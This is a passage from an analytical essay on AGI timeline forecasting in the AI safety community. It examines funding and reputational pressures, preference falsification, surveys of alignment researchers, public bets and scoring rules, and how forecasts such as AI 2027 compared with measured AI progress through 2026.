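Safety organisations compete for grants, and funders' timelines affect which projects look worthwhile. Benson-Tilsen says he discussed human intelligence enhancement with more than five funders in or near the safety community. Such enhancement might eventually produce better safety researchers, but he recalls that all of the funders dismissed it on the grounds that timelines are short.

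This is one person's recollection of a few conversations about an idea he wanted people to take seriously. Funders who turn down a proposal may also give the reason least likely to start an argument. Someone who thought intelligence enhancement was unethical or unlikely to work could instead say that timelines are short.

If Benson-Tilsen's account is accurate, applicants have a reason to keep late forecasts to themselves. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 will find it easier to get money for a two-year project than for a twenty-year one, and may decide not to mention 2050 in the application. The funder then sees another applicant who seems to share their timelines. The community's published work would also look as if it came from people who expect AGI soon, because the longer projects never got started.

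Early dates also help recruit people. When a reader asked what the careers guide was for, its author replied that, in his experience, nothing makes people take AI risk more seriously than believing that powerful AI might arrive soon. He added that he preferred to be open about what he thinks rather than tailor the message. Even an equally scrupulous organiser will probably talk about early dates more often after seeing that they attract volunteers and later dates don't.

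Standing within the community is harder to measure. One forum user noticed that people sometimes adopt the views of leading figures and organisations to gain status or resources, or to fit in. The user thought agreeing with the consensus feels safe because a mistake then seems less like one's own fault, as it does for Scharfstein and Stein's managers. But status doesn't always favour agreement, and the user also warned against the opposite habit of collecting strange opinions to seem interesting.

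The label "AGI-pilled" may strengthen the pressure because it combines the belief that AGI is coming soon with the belief that the stakes are high. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and thinks it could kill everyone holds only the second belief, but arguably takes the subject as seriously as anyone. If people use the label as praise, someone who expects AGI late can seem not to have understood the stakes.

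### Planning for dates that aren't the most likely

A funder may support only short projects without expecting AGI soon. Many people argue that work aimed at early AGI has more leverage, meaning that each hour or dollar makes more difference if AGI does come early. One of Taylor's critics made this argument in 2019, drawing on work by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, and early work on a problem usually achieves more than later work, so an extra year of work makes more difference.

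Someone who accepts the argument might divide their effort in proportion to probability times leverage. The numbers below are invented, but the probabilities are the same as in the publicity example.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| In the 2030s | 40% | 2 | 40% |
| Later | 40% | 1 | 20% |

This person gives AGI before 2030 a 20% chance but spends 40% of their time preparing for it. If the chance within the 2030s is spread evenly across the decade, their median forecast is the middle of 2037. A colleague who mistook their shares of effort for probabilities would put the median in the middle of 2032, five years too early. If the colleague then deferred to that date, they would be adopting a forecast the person never made, even though the person's plan was reasonable.

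One forum writer, considering whether to take a master's degree, adjusted a timeline for leverage. The result gave 44% to the years before 2029, 24% to 2029–2032, 19% to 2033–2036 and 13% to later years. On these figures the degree wasn't worth the time, because the student might miss the most critical years. The writer compared this to arriving at a fire late with a better hose. Someone who saw only the percentages could easily repeat them as a forecast.

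Another reply to Taylor's critics suggested a simple safeguard of estimating how likely each outcome is before considering how much it matters. People can also report both sets of numbers. The forecaster who gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years separated the two questions fairly clearly in a reply to Ord's essay on timelines. The forecaster argued separately that most people should concentrate on early dates because their work would have more leverage, so readers can accept the forecast without this advice, or the advice without the forecast.

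Ord agrees that governments and most other institutions should prepare more for early AGI, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it instead of just insuring against it. For example, a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner. That removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value, so writing one may still be the best choice for someone who is good at it. Another reader thought the community was also bad at preparing for early AGI, since hardly any research on problems other than controlling AI explains how to solve them in a short time.

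Forethought questioned the leverage argument a few weeks before Ord's essay appeared. Its researchers compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agreed that people who can work on AI risk immediately may achieve more if the date is 2027. But they estimated that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more with a date of 2035 than with 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

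This analysis reaches a different conclusion for funders than for researchers. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, because new projects have no time to grow and there are few people to hire. Forethought concluded that money for preventing a takeover probably has the most leverage if AGI is closer to ten years away than two, and that work on making the future go well in other respects has the most if AGI is more than ten years away. Forethought called this a rough note and wasn't confident in its methods.

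On this view, Benson-Tilsen's funders had less reason than researchers to focus on the next few years. But they weren't necessarily wrong to turn him down. If intelligence enhancement means helping to produce cleverer children, those children would still be in primary school at the end of a ten-year timeline.

Some people defend a focus on early dates by saying that work for later dates can wait if AGI turns out to be far away, but that they will have only one chance to prepare if it is close. This is persuasive for a six-month research project, but less so for training students or building a new field of research, which may take ten years however urgently people want the results.

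*AI 2027* shows how the public can come to treat a scenario's date as a prediction. According to one co-author, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time Kokotajlo changed it to 2028, the draft was nearly final and rewriting it would have taken a lot of work. The co-author's own median was 2031, but the co-author considered 2027 plausible and thought it important to warn people that events could move very fast. The co-author also said the team hadn't explicitly chosen the date to attract attention.

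The AI 2027 team held a survey to choose the scenario's title. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He later said that only the third, the one without a year in it, would have been better than the title they used. Many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction, and Ord expects critics to treat it as a failed one if 2027 passes quietly.

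### Rewards for later dates

Forecasters who predict an early date can be embarrassed within a few years, much sooner than those who predict a late one. Those who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to add a few years. The safest date to predict may be about 15 years away, which is soon enough to justify a grant but too far off to check before the grant ends.

Safety advocates also worry that false alarms will make people ignore later warnings. In 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives had warned that AI could cause human extinction, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum feared that these warnings had been "too successful too soon". The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and imagined that by 2028 people would find the alarm silly. Politicians who had supported the cause would be embarrassed and reluctant to support it again, possibly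 just as the danger was becoming real.

Several readers doubted this. They expected AI to keep doing impressive things even if AGI took another 20 or 30 years, and thought this would make the public more worried over time. Another reader replied that people might instead enjoy using impressive AI, see little serious harm and conclude that the pessimists had nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

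Advocates who talk to officials feel this tension most directly. A minister who is told to expect AGI in 2027 may act quickly, but may stop listening if it hasn't arrived by 2028. Ord advises people to avoid statements that would discredit them if AGI takes longer than expected. He suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. One reader who had tried a similar message on friends said the friends found it "pathetically vague".

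Many AI researchers also had a professional reason to be cautious. The field has gone through "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they promised. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, one participant wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019, and that many of them feared losing money and credibility if another wave of hype collapsed. Researchers who remembered earlier winters were especially wary and saw a late forecast as a sign of scientific seriousness.

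Whether the pressure favors short or long timelines depends on the audience. An investor or a new recruit may respond best to an early date, while an official or an older professor may respond better to a late one. A researcher who talks to all of them can stress different parts of one forecast, or say nothing. In the 2019 discussion, one participant gave the example of a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst and so avoids expressing an unpopular view under their real name. The student can't admit to hiding the view, because that would reveal that there was something to hide.

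## Private doubt, public agreement and ways to detect the gap

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating a view in public that one doesn't hold in private, because honesty would be socially damaging. A student who hides an unpopular view to protect a career is doing this. If many people at a lab did the same about timelines, a visitor would think they agreed when they didn't.

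### How hidden doubt lasts and how it ends

Kuran developed the idea partly to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many people who took part. In his account, each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before joining it.

Suppose ten researchers at a lab all say they expect AGI by 2030, but nine of them privately doubt it. One doubter says so openly. Two others will speak only after two colleagues have, and the remaining six are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues respectively. Nobody follows the first dissenter, so nine of the ten still appear to agree. Now suppose one of the two who were waiting for two dissenters gets an offer from another company and becomes willing to speak after only one. She speaks, which is enough for the next person, and soon all nine doubters have spoken.

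No private forecast changed in this invented example, and a confidential poll would have found nine doubters from the start. In an information cascade, people believe what they say, so a confidential poll would find agreement. Kuran's model also applies to people who hide a belief in short timelines. Some people who first named early dates after ChatGPT may have believed in them for years.

A group can also misjudge what its members believe without anyone lying. In pluralistic ignorance, many members doubt a view but each believes that the others accept it. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's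 at about 7.

Prentice and Miller also questioned students at the start and end of a term. The men's attitudes moved toward the norm they had wrongly imagined, while the women's did not. If beliefs about timelines shift in the same way, newcomers to AI safety could come to expect AGI sooner because they overestimate how many of their colleagues expect it soon.

### What alignment researchers thought their colleagues expected

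In 2024 the software company AE Studio made a similar comparison among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 researchers. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first giving their own views and later guessing the community's.

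Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, by the spring of 2029, but they predicted that the community did. Berg and colleagues found a similar pattern for superintelligence within five years. These results are the most direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance about timelines, and the direction of the gap fits the reports of pressure toward short timelines.

The respondents predicted quite accurately which kinds of research their colleagues considered promising. But they overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much the community valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

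AE Studio found a related mistake when it surveyed about 250 effective altruists about which causes were most promising. Respondents expected the community to rate work on AI risk at 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. The company suggested that members had mistaken large funders' priorities for the community's. People may misjudge the community's timelines in a similar way if they hear most often from those with the shortest timelines.

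The sample weakens the timeline result, because AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong. One reader suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with little involvement in the field. The company replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. But if senior researchers had shorter timelines and didn't answer, the respondents could have judged the community's timelines correctly while having longer ones themselves.

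The five-point scale also does not record probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance within five years would disagree with a statement that they expect it by then. But they may plan for it and discuss it every day, so colleagues could easily conclude that they do expect it. Respondents could therefore have misjudged one another without anyone concealing a forecast.

### Dates or automation? The Mechanize dispute

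In April 2025 Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces and training data to help AI automate the whole economy. Erdil had long timelines. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered the public bet against short timelines in April 2022, and Barnett wrote *Updating my AI timelines* later that year. If the safety community punishes people for long timelines, these three were obvious targets.

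Barnett says that a prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" on X for co-founding an AI company. One critic replied that the offence was instead taking money from people who wanted to make AI safer and using the results to speed it up. Others thought donors never had reason to assume that Epoch shared their fears. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported a backlash outside the community against the company's aim of replacing all human workers.

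These complaints are about what the founders were building and who had paid for their earlier work. The founders described the dispute in much the same way, writing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that critics "tell us that our work will destroy the world".

The founders also disagreed about timelines. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives their median dates for US economic growth exceeding 5% a year as 2055–2060 for Erdil and 2035–2040 for Barnett. Barnett, once known for long timelines, now argued for the shorter one. Critics condemned the founders together even though their medians were about 20 years apart, so their timelines are a poor explanation for the anger.

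Attitudes to timelines and to risk are hard to separate completely. One forum user said that ten years earlier, someone who thought global poverty was much more important than AGI could have led a university effective altruism group, but that some members were now "pretty mean" to people who doubted that AGI was close. Another member replied that expert opinion had changed, so the same position now needed more argument.

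The dispute could also indirectly reduce disagreement about timelines. Some people concluded that safety organisations should hire staff who share their values. An Epoch employee objected that a community relying only on committed safety advocates for its forecasts would create an intellectual bubble. If people who expect AGI late also tend to worry less about it, hiring only people who are worried would exclude many late forecasters, even if employers never asked about timelines.

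### How readers treated the critics

Critics of the arguments for short timelines were received much better when they had not also founded a company. In 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examined the scenario's forecasting models at great length. Eli Lifland, who helped build those models, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed with parts of it, accepted others and promised several changes. LessWrong then released a narrated version on its audio feed, which carries posts that moderators have selected or that have at least 125 points.

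The main complaint about tone was that the title of titotal's critique called the models "bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, made this complaint in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, but thanked titotal for the substance. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay also argued about status. One wanted people to stop criticising others for seeking prestige, or at least to apply that criticism consistently.

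Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also faced few public consequences for his dissent. He began his debate with Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, by saying that the community was neglecting plans that would take longer to produce results. One reader who shared his doubts about early AGI still found Demski more persuasive. This reader thought Benson-Tilsen had missed the best argument, that language models were very bad at acting on their own.

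People with late timelines may still have felt alone. In December 2022, one of them asked in the comments on *Updating my AI timelines* how many others were "still around here". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026, asked which parts of it the commenter rejected. The commenter replied with a detailed list of objections, which Kokotajlo said might be the best critique the story had ever received.

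These cases are good evidence that the forums reward careful dissent. Votes there are anonymous, so readers can support a critic without their colleagues knowing. But readers may upvote a post for its effort rather than its conclusion, and people who expected a hostile reception would not have posted. An engineer at a frontier lab may also have neither of the protections that titotal and Erdil had. Erdil worked for an organisation that invited him to argue for late dates on its own podcast, and titotal writes under a pseudonym.

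### Whether people will sign their names

The most direct way to look for preference falsification is to ask lab staff for timeline forecasts, with some randomly assigned to answer under their names and others anonymously. If the anonymous group gave later dates, that would be strong evidence of pressure toward short timelines. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Some employees might not trust a promise of anonymity. In a list experiment, they never have to state their view directly. Half the staff see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I expect AGI after 2040". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of staff agree with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which ones. The method needs large groups. With 60 people in each half, the margin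 of error would be roughly 35 percentage points.

An open letter gives a rough idea of how often lab employees withhold their names. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list from that day contains 1,134 people, of whom 267 (24%) did not give their names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August, the total had risen to 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

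The anonymous signatories weren't contradicting their bosses, since Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a statement from OpenAI saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Some staff may have feared strangers online or future employers more than their current managers. More would probably have withheld their names on a question where management disagreed with them.

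An earlier letter fits that guess. The Hill reported that six of 13 current and former lab employees stayed anonymous when they asked companies to let staff criticise them openly over AI risk. That share is much higher, but the group was tiny and included people who had already left.

Neither letter asked about timelines, but one anonymous Anthropic employee commented on "Pacing the Frontier" that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". An employee at Meta, writing under his own name, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. The anonymous comment could be an accurate account of one office, but it describes what colleagues believe, which is the kind of judgement that AE Studio's respondents got wrong.

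Company review can make employees' public statements differ from their private opinions, even when they want to speak. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and posts for anything unflattering. The researcher said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive late may also be unwelcome to a company promising rapid progress, though it isn't exactly a downside. Transformer granted the researcher anonymity because of concerns about professional retaliation.

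### Asking before discussion and rewarding accuracy

Researchers can also collect forecasts before and after a group discussion. If the forecasts move closer together, the change could come from shared evidence, deference or a wish to fit in. A third, confidential forecast would help separate these. Someone who moved from 2045 to 2035 in front of the group but wrote 2045 in private probably wanted to fit in.

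The Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss the risk of AI catastrophe, rather than timelines, for about two months. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%. So long discussion doesn't always produce agreement. But the institute had recruited these people because they disagreed, and none of them depended on the others for a promotion.

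Payment for accuracy gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is

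*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Forecasters control only one part of their expected score, the squared difference between the probability they report and the one they believe, so they do best by reporting what they believe. A researcher who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance but says 50% to please colleagues worsens their expected score by 0.09. This penalty encourages honesty only if they care more about the score than about their colleagues' approval, so organisers should also keep individual forecasts confidential.

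A scoring rule also needs an outcome, and a forecast for 2045 won't have one for many years, so forecasting projects rely on nearer questions or on substitutes. LEAP used one such substitute when it asked experts to predict the panel's own future verdict, and this caused the confusion over the panel's published results.

The economist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a method for choosing among answers without knowing the outcome. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The method relies on well-informed people often knowing that most others are mistaken. AE Studio collected both answers and predictions, and "no AGI within five years" was the surprisingly popular answer. This is only a hint, because the method assumes honest answers and can fail if the minority's special information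 is wrong.

### Barnett's bet

A bet rewards accuracy and publicly tests conviction. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones in April 2022 and bet that no more than one of them would happen by a given date. Four were high scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run using a billion dollars' worth of hardware or a comparably large amount of computation, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

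Two people accepted. One bet $500 at even odds on the period up to January 2026. The other risked $1,500 to win $500 on the period up to January 2030.

Barnett lost confidence quickly. After an AI system did unexpectedly well on the mathematics test, he downloaded the questions and found that many were routine exercises; he later estimated that about 80% needed little insight. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and almost three years before the first deadline. He didn't think he had strictly lost yet, but he was sure enough that he would lose and didn't want to win on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both men paid.

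In his retrospective, Barnett was surprised that more people hadn't taken the bet. One reader pointed out that dozens or perhaps hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines must have seen the offer, and wondered whether the low uptake had to do with "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". If people had been exaggerating how soon they expected AGI, we would expect them to be reluctant to bet.

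But people who sincerely expected AGI soon also had good reasons to refuse the bet. They would be risking $1,500 to win $500, so they needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would happen by 2030. The "fire alarm" post had claimed only that the chance of dangerous AI was above 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu argued that the milestones were easier to reach than that, but someone could believe the post and still not be 75% sure of them. The bet also tied up money for almost eight years for a return of 33%, less than some readers expected from the stock market. And anyone who thought AGI might kill everyone had little reason to value winnings in 2030.

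Bettors can solve the last problem by having the sceptic pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid in advance and will collect a larger sum if the world still exists in 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a series of two-year contracts, so nobody had to wait until the end to be paid.

Taking a bet also doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects to win it. Barnett said he expected to lose his 2030 bet on slow progress, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to make it worthwhile.

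Barnett's concession settled only part of the disagreement. By March 2023 he had moved his median date for AI that could score very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. He kept the second date much later because he thought regulation, wars and other setbacks could cause long delays. One reader argued that he should accept the "fire alarm" post's dates of 2025 to 2029 because he had lost the bet, but Barnett disagreed. Before conceding, he had worried that losing would destroy his credibility. Another reader told him it wouldn't, because he had made a bet and hardly anyone had been willing to take the other side.

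## Whether forecasts were distorted: the evidence from track records

Barnett lost his bet to people with shorter timelines because he expected too little of AI. One bet can't show whether short timelines in general owe more to evidence or to social pressure, but much larger sets of forecasts have resolved since then, and they allow a better check.

### Signs of distortion

If social pressure distorts forecasts toward early dates, most errors should be overestimates of AI progress. Forecasters should also be overconfident, giving ranges so narrow that the truth often falls outside them. Their forecasts should change with the mood of the people around them, even without new evidence, and an outsider should be able to predict some of those changes.

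The last sign follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule behind Shah's complaint. The change a person expects in their own probability should be zero:

E[*p*(next year)] = *p*(today)

Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and is about to take a job in Berkeley. She has noticed that people who move there become more confident that AGI will come soon, and she expects to say 50% a year from now. If she thinks they learn something important there, she should raise her forecast now, because it should already reflect the good reasons she expects to find. If she thinks they just absorb the local opinion, she should plan to resist it.

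The rule allows large changes. It also allows changes that will probably go in one direction, as long as a less likely but larger change in the other direction balances them. For example, suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does. They expect to wait ten years on average. If a year passes without AGI, they still expect to wait ten years, so their expected date moves one year later. There was a 90% chance of that change and a 10% chance that AGI would arrive nine years before their expected date, so the average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

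A forecaster whose predicted date moves a year later every year may still be consistent. A long run of changes toward earlier dates is harder to reconcile with consistency, and suggests that the original forecast was too late or that AI progressed unusually fast.

The rule also limits how much a probability should swing. If nobody can predict the changes, their variances add up, so the squares of all the changes should sum to *p*(1 − *p*) on average by the time the answer is known. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.21. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so about five such swings reach that total. Someone who goes from 30% to 50% and back every year for a decade is almost certainly reacting to noise. But few people have published their probability for one fixed year often enough for this test, and most records contain only medians.

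### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, asked its followers to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The respondents, most of them early in their careers, closely resemble the people who supposedly feel pressure toward early dates. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

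| Question | Level when the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
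| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

If the forecasters had been exaggerating how fast AI was improving, the results should have fallen short of their forecasts. That happened only on SWE-bench Verified. AI did much better than forecast on Cybench and OSWorld, and the companies earned almost twice as much as forecast.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old. Epoch AI put the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have been too low even from the correct figure, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

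Respondents also misjudged public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Although this error concerns public opinion rather than AI, it is the sort one would expect from an insular group, since people who spend their days discussing AI with each other may overestimate how much everyone else worries about it.

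The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% seems to have come from combining the earlier and later forecasts. Forecasters overreacted to o3 but still ended up closer to the truth.

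Respondents weren't badly overconfident either. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 111 to 149 people gave a usable one for each question. The ranges contained the correct answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Across all seven numerical questions, including the one on public concern, the figure was about 77%, close to the intended 80%. People who chose to give a range were probably more careful than those who didn't, so the whole group may have been less well calibrated.

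Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the others, but they were about as accurate. On the tests most relevant to AI research, their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for everyone else, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

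### Who expected too little

Forecasts over a longer period more clearly underestimated AI progress. In Todd's scoring of the 18 months up to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders.

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of its members, but he forecast a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July.

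Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who named the San Francisco Consensus, was one of the few who had predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

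Todd has a reason to want the sceptics to be wrong. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. But he also listed his own errors, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high, and anyone can check the test scores.

These errors are also not independent, which is the larger problem. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. When the faster trend continued, his forecasts for different tests all turned out too low. If progress had slowed again, the same forecasters might have overestimated everything. A dozen underestimates may therefore be closer to one independent error than to twelve.

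Even so, pressure toward early dates should produce the opposite of that surprise. If such pressure affected the experts' near-term forecasts, it was too weak to offset whatever led them to expect slow progress.

### Predictions that missed

Company leaders and other well-known figures made dated predictions that failed. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks 12 of what it considers the loudest public claims about AI. Five had come due by mid-August, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four predicted advances too early. Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Amodei expected it to write 90% of code, and Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Altman said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would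 join the workforce in 2025.

Five well-publicized predictions are a poor sample of what people in AI believe. Journalists and readers remember a failed bold claim much better than a cautious survey answer, such as a forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem. Hinton's prediction about radiologists also predates the pressure that people have described since 2022.

Some of the forecasts that missed look more accurate a few months later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic was saying its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. Amodei's 90% forecast was wrong on timing, and one AI company isn't the whole software industry, but he was much closer to the truth than a forecast of slow progress would have been. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever leaders promise within six months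 tends to take six to 18 months.

Anthropic has also predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to define this prediction precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance. He thought the company deserved some credit for naming a date, but wished it had also predicted the steps along the way. His criticism suggests that well-known safety researchers don't simply adopt the dates that labs announce, even when they think society is badly unprepared for AI.

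Lab leaders want to attract investors and staff, so their forecasts are the best place to look for distortion. Those forecasts did err on the optimistic side, as these incentives would suggest. But an error of a few months is small compared with the errors of people who had no product to sell. Leaders can also affect whether their predictions come true by putting more people and computers on the task, so optimism about their own plans is different from optimism about AI in general.

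### How *AI 2027* held up

*AI 2027* is the most useful test of the safety community's forecasts, because its writers made many specific predictions in it and graded them. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland explained that a vague story is more likely to come true, but the team chose a detailed one because it gives people something to test, even if that particular story is unlikely.

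The AI Futures Project concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading company was valued at $500 billion in June in the scenario, and OpenAI reached that value in October. OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

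The 65% figure depends on how the team combined the results. Almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first to stop them from dominating. Taking the median of the individual predictions gives 84%. The team preferred the lower figure, so it at least didn't choose the method that made its scenario look best.

By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. This was higher than their earlier estimate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores.

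An estimate of the pace can be turned into a new date. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding at the leading company about 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace, the same step takes 1.75 / 0.75, or about 2.3 years, and happens in the middle of 2027. At 60%, it happens in early 2028. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario slows by the same proportion, which it might not.

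The scenario was therefore too fast on most measures, as one would expect if pressure had pushed its writers toward early dates. Yet Todd counted it among the most accurate forecasts he examined. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was already earning about $65 billion. The scenario was also based on the date one writer thought most likely, and the writers' median estimates were later than that when they published it.

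### The writers' changes of mind

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
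| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In April 2026 both moved about a year and a half earlier again. Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2022 pass the test of predictability fairly well. His median moved about four years later and then earlier, so a bet on the direction of the last change would probably have lost. Some of the move later should be expected when another year passes without AGI.

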